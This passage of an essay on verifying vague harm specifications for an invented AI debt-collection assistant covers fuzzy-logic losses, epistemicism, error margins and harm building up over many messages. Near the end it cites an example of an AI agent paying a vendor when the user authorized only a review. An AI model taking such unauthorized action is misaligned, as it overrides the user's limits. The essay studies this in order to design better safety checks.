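Suppose training ends with a score of 0.9. If the specification joins its requirements with "and", each is met to degree 0.9 or more, because a t-norm never gives a result higher than its lowest input. For "not harmful", that means p is at most 42. This limits p but doesn't rule out harm, because a conversation at 42 could still be harmful if the threshold is 41.

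"Or" is more dangerous. Suppose the lender requires every message to be gentle or brief, and one message is gentle to degree 0.5 and brief to degree 0.5. Łukasiewicz's "or" gives it a perfect score of 1, although it is neither clearly gentle nor clearly brief. Taking the maximum of the two degrees gives 0.5, which is a better warning.

Gerla describes a graded approach in which a proof establishes a minimum degree of truth. With Łukasiewicz's t-norm, if A is at least 0.9 true and "if A then B" is at least 0.8 true, then B is at least 0.7 true. If another proof shows that B is at least 0.75 true, the engineers can keep the higher figure. This is close to sound verification, since the actual degree can't be lower than the proven minimum. Gerla adds that a complete proof system of this kind seems possible only with Łukasiewicz's t-norm, which handles duplicates worst.

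Another approach is to prove that the loss is zero exactly when the whole specification is met. DL2, a differentiable logic proposed in 2019, has such a theorem. Its loss for "a is at most b" is a − b, or 0 if that is negative. If the limit is 50, a conversation at p = 53 has a loss of 3 and one at p = 47 has a loss of 0. "And" adds two losses and "or" multiplies them.

In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object that this result is of little use because in practice the loss is never exactly 0. The theorem also doesn't explain why reducing a loss from 3 to 2 should bring a network closer to meeting its specification. They conclude that satisfaction itself should come in degrees, and point out that a yes-or-no test can pass one network and fail another that behaves almost identically.

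The objection is convincing about training but less so about the final check, where the lender wants to know whether any conversation crosses the line, even slightly.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

In May 2026, the same group of researchers introduced Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) to reconcile the needs of logic and training. Its losses run from minus infinity to plus infinity. A lower loss means a truer statement, and a loss of 0 or less counts as satisfied. The loss for "p is at most 50" is p − 50, so the network still gets a training signal after it meets the requirement, whereas DL2's loss stays at 0.

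"Not A" has the loss −a, and "if A then B" has the loss b − a. The main versions of "and" and "or" depend on a setting called hardness, written k here:

"A and B" = (1/k) ln(eᵏᵃ + eᵏᵇ)

"A or B" = −(1/k) ln(e⁻ᵏᵃ + e⁻ᵏᵇ)

As k grows, "and" approaches the higher of the two losses and "or" approaches the lower. These limits are the ordinary yes-or-no rules on this scale. For any finite k, both are associative and shadow-lifting. By the impossibility result they can't also be idempotent, but stating a requirement twice adds only a small amount to its loss, (ln 2)/k, or about 0.14 when k is 5. QLL also has a second "and", which adds the losses. It comes from linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof can't freely copy or discard.

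Flinkow and colleagues prove that a requirement holds exactly when its loss is 0 or less, but only at infinite hardness, and training uses finite hardness. Suppose a message narrowly misses the limits for both "gentle" and "brief", with a loss of 0.1 for each. At a hardness of k = 5, the loss for "gentle or brief" is 0.1 − 0.14 = −0.04, so the requirement counts as met although the message fails both parts. For this single "or", the engineers could compensate by lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.14.

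Capucci and colleagues' adequacy theorem covers every value of the loss. In QLL a proof has a numerical value, and by the theorem e^(−loss) equals the highest value that proofs of the specification can reach. They interpret this number as the degree to which the network satisfies the specification. A loss of 0 gives 1, a loss of 2 gives about 0.14, and a loss of −2 gives about 7.4. Reducing the loss therefore always increases satisfaction, which answers the objection to DL2.

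But the theorem applies to one input at a time, while "never harmful" is a claim about all inputs. QLL can't yet express "for every input" when there are infinitely many, so Capucci and colleagues leave the search for the worst input outside the logic. This is a general problem for such logics. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, reports that among several well-known fuzzy logics, only Gödel's has a sound and complete extension to "for every" and "there is", and that its connectives are unsuitable for gradient descent. Flinkow and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't proved a bound linking a trained network's loss to whether the network meets the exact requirement.

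QLL isn't a theory of vagueness either. The loss p − 50 measures the distance from a line at 50, and somebody has to choose that line first. When p is exactly 50, the loss and its negative are both 0, so "harmful" and "not harmful" both count as satisfied.

### Tests on image classifiers

Flinkow and colleagues tested QLL on small networks that classify images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The tests didn't involve language or harm, and every requirement was exact from the start. The requirements had to hold for every image within a small distance of a test image, and a verifier called Marabou had 30 seconds to prove or disprove each case.

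The table gives the percentage of cases that Marabou proved, shown as the mean and standard deviation over five training runs. QLL and STL both use a hardness of 5. A dash means the researchers report no result.

| Requirement | No logic | Fuzzy logics | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class scores highest (MNIST) | 0 | 0 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |
| Correct class scores highest (Fashion-MNIST) | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 23.2 ± 9.6 |
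| Correct class beats every class in the opposite group, clothing or footwear (Fashion-MNIST) | 19.0 ± 0.0 | – | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 87.2 ± 12.3 |
| Correct class scores above a fixed limit (MNIST) | 2.0 ± 1.9 | – | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
| Correct class scores above a fixed limit (Fashion-MNIST) | 0 | – | 15.2 ± 9.3 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 |

QLL's advantage is large on the first three requirements. On the clothing and footwear requirement, it reached 97.4 ± 2.5 with a hardness of 1, while STL reached 28.4 ± 16.0 at its best setting. STL and QLL tie on the fixed-limit requirement because it contains no "and" or "or". Both beat DL2 there, probably because DL2's signal vanishes once a requirement is met.

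The spreads are also large, and a standard deviation of 23.2 around an average of 46.0 means the result depended heavily on the random starting point of training. Marabou ran out of time on another 30.0% of those cases, so it disproved the remaining 24%. QLL didn't clearly beat STL in a test with photographs of dice, where the requirement was never to predict two opposite faces together. Their best settings scored almost the same, at 82.9 ± 7.2 for QLL and 82.4 ± 18.9 for STL. Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative and say they can't adequately explain why QLL works as well as it does.

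The most useful result for a verifier is that the choice of fuzzy logic can make a search miss violations. After training with Gödel logic on the first requirement, the researchers searched for violations using the same logic's loss and found none near 94.7% of the test images. When they searched with QLL's loss instead, that figure fell to 0.3%, and Marabou proved the requirement for none of the images. The first search missed violations because Gödel logic's gradient gave it little guidance.

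The lender could still use such a logic to train its assistant. With a loss of p − 40, training would push conversations below the borderline region. The engineers should then discard the score and prove separately that p stays below 40 in every state the assistant can reach. A badly chosen t-norm might waste some training time, but it couldn't make the proof wrong.

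## Treating the threshold as sharp but unknown

A proof that p stays below 40 avoids the whole borderline region, but the guard it relies on also blocks conversations at 45 that may be acceptable. Epistemicists think there is a fact about whether those conversations are acceptable. On their view, exactly one threshold in the invented debt-collection example is correct, like the single privileged perspective in List and colleagues' theorem. Nobody can know which threshold it is, so the engineers would have to act safely without that knowledge.

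### The case for two truth values

Timothy Williamson's main argument starts from two principles about truth, which Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, sets out. Suppose a reviewer says that a conversation at p = 50 is harmful. What the reviewer says is true if and only if the conversation is harmful, and false if and only if it is not harmful. Now suppose the statement is neither true nor false:

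1. It isn't true, so the conversation is not harmful.
2. It isn't false, so it is not the case that the conversation is not harmful.
3. These two results contradict each other, so the statement must be true or false after all.

Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, explains how someone who believes in truth-value gaps can resist the argument. They can accept that "it is harmful" and "it is true that it is harmful" are each true whenever the other is. But at p = 50 the shorter sentence has no truth value, while the longer one is false. Denying the longer sentence therefore doesn't require denying the shorter one, and the argument's first step fails.

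Wright thinks it is a mistake to treat borderline cases as truth-value gaps. Competent judges may reasonably disagree about a borderline case, but if the statement were neither true nor false, both of their verdicts would be mistaken. Wright prefers to say that the matter is open, which is consistent with either verdict. Someone who says this does not deny that the statement is true or false, so Williamson's argument does not apply to them.

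The better case for epistemicism comes from comparing it with the alternatives. Williamson (2016) calls standard logic "well-tested, simple and powerful" and treats vagueness as a problem about knowledge rather than logic. MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, adds that the rival theories have hidden boundaries too, although he rejects such boundaries himself. If there are truth-value gaps, there is still a point where "harmful" becomes true. If truth comes in degrees, there is a point where the degree reaches 1. The debt-collection example assumes that both points are at 60, but nobody could find them for the real word "harmful". Giving up classical logic is a large sacrifice, and a theory that still has a hidden boundary gains very little from it.

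### What could fix the boundary?

The main objection to epistemicism is that nothing seems to fix the threshold at one exact point. Weatherson (2003) sets out John Burgess's version of this objection in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*. Words get their meanings from more basic facts, roughly those about how people use them, and people's use of "rich" doesn't seem to determine an exact amount of money. Similarly, a panel's even split at p = 50 doesn't seem to settle whether the threshold is 49 or 51.

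Williamson replies that use determines meaning in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he compares this to long-term weather forecasting, where tiny causes have large and unpredictable effects. This explains why people couldn't calculate the threshold, but not why there is one, since a complicated process can also fail to set one.

He also argues that a simple statement is false unless something makes it true. Epistemicists can therefore borrow any rival's account of when simple statements are true and count the rest as false.

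In the debt-collection example, a rival would count "harmful" as true only from 60 upwards, so the threshold would be 60. By the same reasoning, the rival would count "acceptable" as true only below 40, so a conversation at 50 would be neither harmful nor acceptable. That is consistent, just as a colour can lie between red and orange. But the limits for "never harmful" and "always acceptable" would be 20 points apart, although many engineers would treat the two requirements as the same. The method also finds the threshold only because the example has exact edges. With a real word, the point where clear truth begins is itself hard to locate.

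Weatherson argues that the default rule fails for vague names. Kilimanjaro has no clear edge, so a rival won't count any statement of the form "Kilimanjaro has mass m" as true. The rule then makes each of these statements false, so "Kilimanjaro has this mass, or that one, or the next" is also false, however long the list. But an epistemicist has to say that one of the masses is right.

MacFarlane doubts that hidden boundaries can explain communication. Not knowing a boundary doesn't by itself prevent understanding, because people can understand "taller than the Empire State Building" without knowing the building's height. But speakers are also free to vary what counts as "large". With the same eleven apples on the table, someone can ask for "the large apple", meaning only the biggest, or for "a few of the large apples". Usually they have no exact size in mind, so there is no exact boundary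 for a listener to identify.

These objections don't refute epistemicism, since its defenders can drop the default rule and insist that use fixes the boundary in some other way. But they leave it without a convincing account of how use does this. Much of its advice about acting under ignorance remains sensible even if the hidden threshold doesn't exist.

### The margin for error

Williamson's explanation of why nobody can find the boundary is that knowledge requires safety from error in very similar cases. With t as the true threshold and m as the margin, the margin-for-error principle says:

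We know that a conversation with score p is not harmful only if every score within m of p is below the threshold t.

This means p must be below t − m. If t is 50 and m is 3, a reviewer can know that a conversation isn't harmful only if p is below 47. At 48 the conversation isn't harmful, but the reviewer can't know that.

This version explains the ignorance of a reviewer who has to estimate p. But even if the lender's software shows that p is exactly 48, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the conversation is harmful. As Dorr points out, a principle of this form can't explain ignorance of necessary truths. If conversations at 48 aren't harmful, they aren't harmful in any situation where "harmful" has its present meaning.

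Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, deals with this by distinguishing two ways in which a sentence could have been false. "Jack is bald" could have been false because Jack had more hair. It could also have been false with his hair exactly as it is, because people used "bald" in a very slightly more demanding way. Speakers wouldn't notice such a shift. Similarly, if people had used "harmful" a little more strictly, the threshold might have been 47, and the reviewer who called the conversation at 48 "not harmful" would have said the same words and been wrong. So the margin applies to the threshold:

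If someone knows that a conversation at p is not harmful, then p is below every threshold within m of the actual threshold t.

The limit is t − m again, but perfect measurement no longer removes it.

The principle also applies to knowledge about one's own knowledge. At p = 45, a reviewer may know that the conversation isn't harmful. But if the threshold had been 47, the reviewer could have known this only below 44. A small shift in use would have taken the knowledge away, so the reviewer doesn't know that they know. Each further level costs another 3 points:

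| What the reviewer can have | Scores where it is possible |
|---|---|
| A true belief that the conversation is not harmful | Below 50 |
| Knowledge that it is not harmful | Below 47 |
| Knowledge that they know this | Below 44 |
| Knowledge at k levels | Below 50 − 3k |

At 17 levels the limit is −1, so nobody can have that much assurance even about a conversation with no pressure in it, but engineers rarely need more than two levels. The principle gives only a necessary condition for knowledge, so a reviewer who guesses carelessly at p = 20 may still not know the answer.

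Some philosophers who accept sharp boundaries reject this explanation. Magidor and Kearns (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, grant for most of the paper that vague words have exact cut-offs, but argue that Williamson's safety principle doesn't explain why people can't know them. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the case for a margin fails when the quantity is the same in all the similar situations. An engineer can still keep a margin as a precaution without claiming that knowledge always requires one.

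### A rule for certification

The engineers don't know the true threshold, but they can subtract 3 from the lowest threshold they can't rule out, which is 40. If the threshold were 40, a conversation at 38 would not be harmful, but nobody could know that. They therefore certify the assistant only if p stays below 37.

The engineers may not be able to rule out 40, even though everyone agrees that conversations below 40 aren't harmful. If people *know* that a conversation at 39 isn't harmful, the margin principle implies that the threshold is above 42. But the engineers can draw that conclusion only if they know that people know this, and they may lack this second level of knowledge near 40.

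A proof that p stays below 40 already covers every acceptable threshold. The extra 3 points protect the lender in case the consensus about 40 is slightly too generous, so the lender should decide whether that protection is worth blocking more messages.

### Inexact measurement

Measurement errors also produce margins. Halpern (2018), in *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, imagines a robot that tastes coffee with a slightly unreliable sensor, which counts sugar in steps of ten grains. The robot reports two cups as equally sweet if their readings are at most one step apart, since identical cups could have given those readings. Cups that differ by one grain always get this report. A chain of such reports can therefore link an unsweetened cup to a very sweet one, even though every reading is a definite number.

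Halpern's model separates the objective facts, such as the number of grains, from the agent's subjective state, such as the reading. An agent *reports* a claim if it is true in every plausible situation that fits the agent's subjective state. A claim is *definitely* true if the objective facts make it true whatever the agent's subjective state.

Suppose the threshold is 50 and a reviewer's estimate of the true score p is always within 1.5 points. The reviewer reports "not harmful" if the estimate is below 48.5, because p must then be below 50. But the reviewer is certain to make this report only if p is below 47, because at 47 or above the estimate could reach 48.5.

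Measurement alone also gives the limit of 47. In Halpern's model, when a claim depends only on the objective facts, "definitely reports" gives the same results as Williamson's operator for clear truth, provided the margin is twice the largest error.

Only half of this margin is needed for soundness, because a reviewer who requires an estimate below 48.5 never clears a harmful conversation. The other 1.5 points account for false alarms, since a harmless conversation between 47 and 50 may not be cleared.

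Halpern is not an epistemicist. In this model, whether coffee counts as sweet can depend on the taster as well as on the sugar, so people need not all share one hidden threshold. An agent's answer can also depend on how many times the agent has been asked. People asked for the first time whether a pile is a heap will probably stick to their answer after one grain is removed. If the questions continue, they will eventually change it, but not always at the same point. Halpern thinks people accept the sorites step because they imagine hearing the question for the first time.

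Halpern also questions one of Williamson's assumptions about inexact knowledge, that someone looking at a crowd of exactly n people can't know that it doesn't contain exactly n − 1. The robot is a counterexample because 16 grains can produce a reading of 2, which 15 grains never produce. A robot that gets this reading and understands its sensor can therefore rule out 15. Margins depend on how a particular instrument works, so the engineers should measure the error of theirs.

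### Adding the margins together

The lender's certificate has to allow for shifts in use, errors in measuring p and differences between the model and the real assistant. Suppose the scoring software can be wrong by up to 2 points, and the real assistant's recorded score can exceed the model's prediction by up to 4:

| Source of uncertainty | Allowance | Limit after subtracting it | What would reduce it |
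|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts in the use of "harmful" | 3 | 37 | Stipulating a threshold |
| Measurement of p | 2 | 35 | Better scoring |
| Difference between model and assistant | 4 | 31 | A more accurate model |

The engineers should therefore prove that the recorded score stays below 31 in the model. The recorded score then stays below 35 in the real assistant, and the true score stays below 37.

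Engineers often combine independent random errors by adding their squares and taking the square root, which would give an allowance of about 5.4 here instead of 9. That is reasonable when the total error can occasionally exceed the allowance. A claim that something *never* happens has to hold even when all the errors are at their worst together, so it requires the full 9.

The allowances also have to be reduced in different ways. Scoring each conversation several times may reduce random measurement error, but the engineers learn nothing from it about how people use "harmful". If the lender stipulates that "harmful" means p of at least 40, the allowance of 3 disappears, because small shifts in ordinary use no longer affect the requirement. The theorem then applies only to the lender's own definition.

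### The probability that a system is harmful

If the threshold is a hidden fact, the engineers can assign probabilities to where it is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60. An assistant whose worst conversation peaks at p = 45 is harmful if the threshold is 45 or lower, so the probability is

(45 − 40)/20 = 0.25

This formula gives the same number as the fuzzy degree of "harmful" and Edgington's verity, but here the number is the chance that the threshold lies at or below 45.

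Suppose the assistant has 1,000 conversations that all peak at 45, where the probability of harm is 25%. They share one threshold, so either all 1,000 are harmful or none are, and the probability that at least one is harmful is still 25%. An engineer who treated them as independent would calculate that at least one is almost certainly harmful. Because the threshold is shared, a long record of conversations at 45 also doesn't make the next one any safer.

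Other risks can be added to the bound. If there is a 2% chance that the real assistant exceeds the modelled peak, the total probability of harm is at most 27%. If the lender wants to keep the risk from the threshold at or below 1%, p can't go above 40.2, which is hardly different from staying below 40.

The even spread of probabilities is an assumption. The engineers could instead use their raters' answers, which would give 21%, the share of the invented panel that called a conversation at 45 harmful. But on Williamson's view, these answers don't measure the true threshold, so there is no strong reason to prefer 21% to the 25% from the even spread.

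Some philosophers doubt that probabilities apply here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Schiffer holds that if Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, we should be as confident that he is both as we are of each alone. Under ordinary probability, the combination would usually be less likely. Epistemicists reply that someone who bets against every possible location of the threshold is certain to lose one of the bets, so they can't treat every location as having no chance. This argument is persuasive if there is a threshold. If there isn't, nobody can lose the bet, and the 25% is just the share of acceptable thresholds on which the assistant is harmful.

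In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed bounding the probability of harm. Their method assigns probabilities to many hypotheses about how the world works and updates them using evidence. Before an AI system acts, the method searches for a plausible hypothesis under which the action is especially dangerous, and blocks the action if the estimated risk is too high. The risk is the probability of violating a safety specification that the method takes as given, so somebody must already have defined "harmful" exactly.

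Evidence would not help in the same way if the threshold were added to the hypotheses. An unexpected injury makes the hypotheses that predicted it more probable, but a transcript at p = 45 fits thresholds of 43 and 47 equally well. A thousand more such transcripts would not favor either threshold, so the probabilities stay where the engineers first set them. If the method looks for the most cautious plausible threshold, it will choose 40, which gives the same result as checking every threshold from 40 to 60.

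### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can ever capture harm completely. Young assumes a "ground truth" function O that classifies every state as harmful or not and is external to the specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the correct classification is before one looks at the specification, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification's information, I, removes. Young's theorem says that

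I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains.

The proof sketch starts from the premise that O, being external, contains information that isn't in I. Perfect capture would require I to fully determine O, so the sketch concludes that perfect capture is impossible. But the premise already means that I(O; I) is less than H(O), which is what the sketch is supposed to prove.

A specification can match the true threshold even though that threshold is an external fact. Suppose the true threshold is 50 and an engineer happens to write 50 in the specification. The specification then classifies every conversation correctly, even though the engineer didn't determine the true threshold. If half of the conversations are harmful, H(O) and I(O; I) are both 1 bit. In general, it follows only that I(O; I) is at most H(O).

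Young also proposes I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values for better-aligned systems. A specification that labels every harmful conversation safe and every safe one harmful would get the maximum value of 1, because the right answer can always be worked out from its label. The ratio also treats missed violations and false alarms alike. If harm scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the true threshold is 50, specifications with thresholds of 45 and 55 both get about 0.76, even though the first forbids every harmful conversation and the second allows some.

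The assumption of a sharp ground truth fits epistemicism well. A supervaluationist would say that there are many acceptable classifications and that nothing selects one of them as O. Young partly recognizes the difficulty by giving "harm" a probability distribution over possible meanings and calling the spread of that distribution semantic entropy. But Young's claim that semantic entropy rules out guaranteed alignment is a conjecture, and in arguing for it Young again infers from nonzero entropy alone that a match is impossible.

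If Williamson is right, a weaker conclusion still holds: an engineer could write a complete specification by luck, but nobody could know that it was complete. The lender can prove that its assistant is never harmful without a complete specification, by using one that forbids every harmful conversation and some harmless ones. Young recommends designing systems to operate safely when their specifications are uncertain, and a limit of 37 on the true pressure score does this without relying on the theorem.

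## Checking long sequences of individually harmless steps

A limit on the pressure score covers the whole conversation so far. A simpler check tests only the next message and blocks it if it would make things noticeably worse. Every message in a long conversation can pass this simpler check while the conversation as a whole becomes plainly harmful.

Suppose that, in the invented debt-collection example, reviewers can't tell apart two conversations whose scores differ by less than 1 point. The engineers decide that the assistant may send any message that adds less than 1 point, and prove that it never sends any other. A conversation then starts at p = 20, and each of the assistant's next 100 messages adds 0.5:

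| Messages sent | 0 | 39 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure score p | 20 | 39.5 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Status | Not harmful | Not harmful | Borderline | Borderline | Harmful | Harmful |

The proof is correct, since every message did add less than 1 point. The engineers make a mistake only if they conclude that the conversation never becomes harmful. That conclusion needs the extra premise that an unnoticeable increase never turns an acceptable conversation into a harmful one, which is the tolerance step of a sorites argument. If they had tried to prove that the score p stays below 40, the induction would have failed, because a message that adds 0.5 can take p from 39.5 to 40.

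### Which message crosses the line?

The message that makes the conversation harmful depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message after which the conversation is harmful | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

For a supervaluationist, exactly one message crosses the line on each precisification, so the engineers' extra premise is false on all of them. But no single message crosses the line on every precisification, so an investigator who asks which message crossed it will get no supertrue answer. The investigator can still say that the conversation ended up harmful, because 70 is above every threshold.

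An epistemicist thinks that one particular message crosses the line and that nobody can know which. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, each message from the 41st to the 80th has a 2.5% chance of crossing it.

Each message in the borderline region lowers the degree to which "not harmful" is true by 0.025. In Łukasiewicz logic, the claim "if the conversation isn't harmful before this message, it isn't harmful after it" is therefore true to degree 0.975. Each step that relies on such a claim lowers the conclusion's guaranteed degree of truth by 0.025, so the guarantee falls to 0.5 after 20 steps and to 0 after 40. A *primer on vagueness* posted to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics describes a longer argument of this kind, in which every premise is at least 0.998 true and the conclusion is completely false.

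The way engineers report the steps can hide this loss. In *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, Dinis (2017) sets out two forms of the argument, one with a single premise that covers every step and one with a separate premise for each step. If "every" takes the lowest degree among its cases, the single premise is 0.975 true however many steps there are, but joining the 40 borderline steps with Łukasiewicz's "and" gives a statement that is true to degree 0.

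Dinis also proposes modelling small changes with nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics that includes infinitely small numbers. Adding two of these gives another infinitely small number, but infinitely many can add up to an ordinary quantity. This explains why tolerance seems right for a few steps and fails for very many. The model is less useful to the lender, since 0.5 isn't infinitely small and 100 messages aren't infinitely many.

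Degree semantics shows where the check went wrong. After each message the conversation is more harmful than before, and that comparison needs no threshold. "At least as harmful as" is transitive, so it carries over from single steps to the whole conversation. "Not noticeably more harmful than" isn't transitive, because it holds between each stage and the one before but not between the last stage and the first, which are 50 points apart.

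### A hundred messages at 0.99

Engineers might hope to detect the build-up by giving each message a fuzzy score and combining the scores with "and". Suppose a reviewer rates every message as harmless to degree 0.99. The result depends on the t-norm:

| Number of messages | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

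The minimum doesn't account for length. The product and Łukasiewicz's t-norm fall as the conversation gets longer, but they don't measure accumulated harm. They would give the same results if the 100 messages went to 100 different customers. They would also fall if half the messages were apologies that lowered the pressure.

All three calculate how true it is that every message is harmless, but the lender wants to know whether the conversation as a whole is harmless. In the example, each message adds only half a point, so a reviewer could reasonably call each one harmless to degree 1. Every t-norm then gives a score of 1, even though the conversation ends at p = 70.

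### Is a harm that nobody notices a harm?

One defence of the step check is that an increase too small to notice doesn't harm anyone. Parfit (1984) tests this idea in *Reasons and Persons* with a thought experiment. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. In the later case, the Harmless Torturers each press a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

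Parfit argues that people who deny the existence of unnoticeable harms and benefits face a sorites of their own. His example is a group of wounded men in the desert who share water from a cart. A thousand people can each add a pint, which gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once the men have a tenth of a pint each, they can't notice any further thousandth. Now assume that:

- (A) nobody's pain can become better or worse unless they could notice the difference;
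- (B) "at least as bad as" is transitive for pains.

It follows that a full pint relieves a man's thirst no more than a tenth of a pint does, which is absurd. Parfit rejects (A). He thinks that someone can mind a pain slightly less, or have a slightly weaker desire for it to stop, without noticing, since people make small mistakes about their other experiences too. Someone who rejects (B) instead has to accept that many acts can together make a pain much worse even though no single act makes it worse. Either way, the fact that nobody notices an act's effects doesn't show that the act is permissible.

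Whether each torturer does harm individually is more controversial. Parfit imagines a Single Torturer who presses the button once, alone, on a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He is inclined to think this is wrong, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to condemn the Harmless Torturers for what they do together. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore acts with tiny effects on many people, but finds Parfit's three main arguments "highly questionable", including the claim that pain can change by an amount too small to notice.

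The 100-message conversation resembles the Bad Old Days, because one assistant sends all the messages and the lender can judge them together. The Harmless Torturers are more like 100 lenders whose assistants each send the same customer one message. Each lender could prove that its assistant adds only half a point, and the customer would still end up at 70. To protect that customer, the lenders would need to share a total.

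### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a similar puzzle about one person's choices. In White's (2017) account, someone wears a device with a dial that goes up to 1,000, and receives $10,000 for each advance. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so at each one she would rather advance and take the money. At 1,000 she would gladly return all $10 million to have the device turned off.

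One reply is that neighbouring settings do differ in how painful they are. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a version of the puzzle by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy in which the self-torturer first tries the settings in various orders and describes the pain each time. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. This is evidence that the second setting is more painful, and she ought to take it into account.

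The lender's invented panel of raters can reveal small differences in the same way. On the bell curve that fits their answers, moving p from 50 to 50.5 would change about 3 in 100 answers from "not harmful" to "harmful", even if no rater could tell the two conversations apart.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how she feels now, and that how she would describe a setting on other occasions doesn't show that she feels a difference now. They suggest that avoiding a life of pain is a "vague project", with no definite point at which it succeeds or fails. A rational person has to do what the project as a whole requires, which permits her to stop even when one more step looks better on its own.

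In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson replies that the puzzle is a sorites about whether each increase in pain is worth the money. Some step isn't worth taking, although which one may be indeterminate or unknowable. In Elson's model, each setting adds 5 units of value from the money and makes the pain about a third worse. The tenth setting is then the best place to stop, and someone who weighs each step correctly will stop there. On this view, deciding one step at a time is safe as long as small harms are counted at their true size, whereas the engineers' check in effect counted them as zero.

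Quinn's own solution was to make a reasonable plan and stick to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* quotes his principle that such a strategy "still binds" if it correctly anticipated everything that came later, including changes in preferences. Sticking to a plan is hard for a person who is offered another $10,000 every week. Software can do it easily because it can apply the same limit to the hundredth message as to the first.

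### Keeping a running total

To apply such a limit, the engineers have to include a running total in the system's state. Let s be the pressure added since the conversation began, so that p = 20 + s. When a message would add d, the assistant sends it only if 20 + s + d is below 40, and adds d to s after sending it. The invariant, that 20 + s is below 40, holds at the start, when s is 0, and the same induction as for the guard at 50 shows that p never reaches 40. If each message adds 0.5, the assistant can send 39, bringing p to 39.5, and the guard blocks the 40th.

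The original proof about single messages is still useful if the engineers also limit the number of messages. If each message adds at most 0.5, p is at most 20 + 0.5n after n messages. A cap of 39 messages therefore keeps p below 40 without anyone having to measure it during the conversation. However, the cap also ends conversations whose messages raise p by much less.

The baseline has to stay fixed. If the engineers block only messages whose scores would exceed the average of the previous ten by 5 points, the check never blocks a message in the example, because each new score from message 10 onwards is 2.75 points above that average. If they compare each score with the score at the start instead, the gap is 20 points at message 40 and 50 points at message 100.

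Rounding can also make the recorded total too low. If the software rounds each increase to the nearest whole number, a hundred increases of 0.4 would take the real score from 20 to 60 while the recorded score stayed at 20. Rounding every increase up to 1 prevents this, but it allows only 19 messages. Measurement errors of up to 0.1 per message can also add up to 3.9 points after 39 messages, so the engineers should rescore the whole conversation from time to time.

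Finally, the total should carry over between a customer's sessions. If s resets to 0 every morning, the theorem covers only one day at a time, and the customer could face nearly 20 points of new pressure every day for a month.

### Harms that do not simply add up

A plain total overstates harm that fades. Suppose a tenth of the added pressure wears off before each new message. Then each message changes s to 0.9s + 0.5. Because s never reaches 5, p stays below 25 and all 100 messages are acceptable. The plain total is still sound, because the real pressure never exceeds the recorded figure, but it blocks 61 messages unnecessarily.

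Harms that reinforce each other are more dangerous, because a plain total understates them. If each message has 5% more effect than the one before, p passes 40 at message 23, whereas adding 0.5 each time would give only 31.5. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that accumulation is "more than a count of small failures". Repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, a request can become more persuasive once the user trusts the system, and details shared for separate tasks can reveal more when combined. The order of messages also matters, and a later message can correct an earlier one. For harms like these, the engineers need an upper limit on what a message can add after *any* possible history, or a score for the whole conversation.

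Some harms are matters of chance. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast the hypothesis that each cigarette does a little damage with the hypothesis that each has a small independent chance of causing a dangerous mutation. A message might likewise have a small chance of revealing the debt to the customer's employer. The engineers can then keep a running total of the chances. If each of 100 messages carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the risk that at least one reveals the debt is at most 1%, whether or not the risks are independent. Parfit warns against ignoring such small chances. If nuclear engineers ignored a one-in-a-million daily chance of catastrophe from each component, and many reactors had many such components, a catastrophe would soon follow.

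A run can also be unsafe without harm building up over its steps. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent asked to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorized only a review. No message in the run reads as harmful, so a running total of harm would miss the problem. To catch it, the state would need to record what the user has authorized.

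### How well do monitors judge whole runs?

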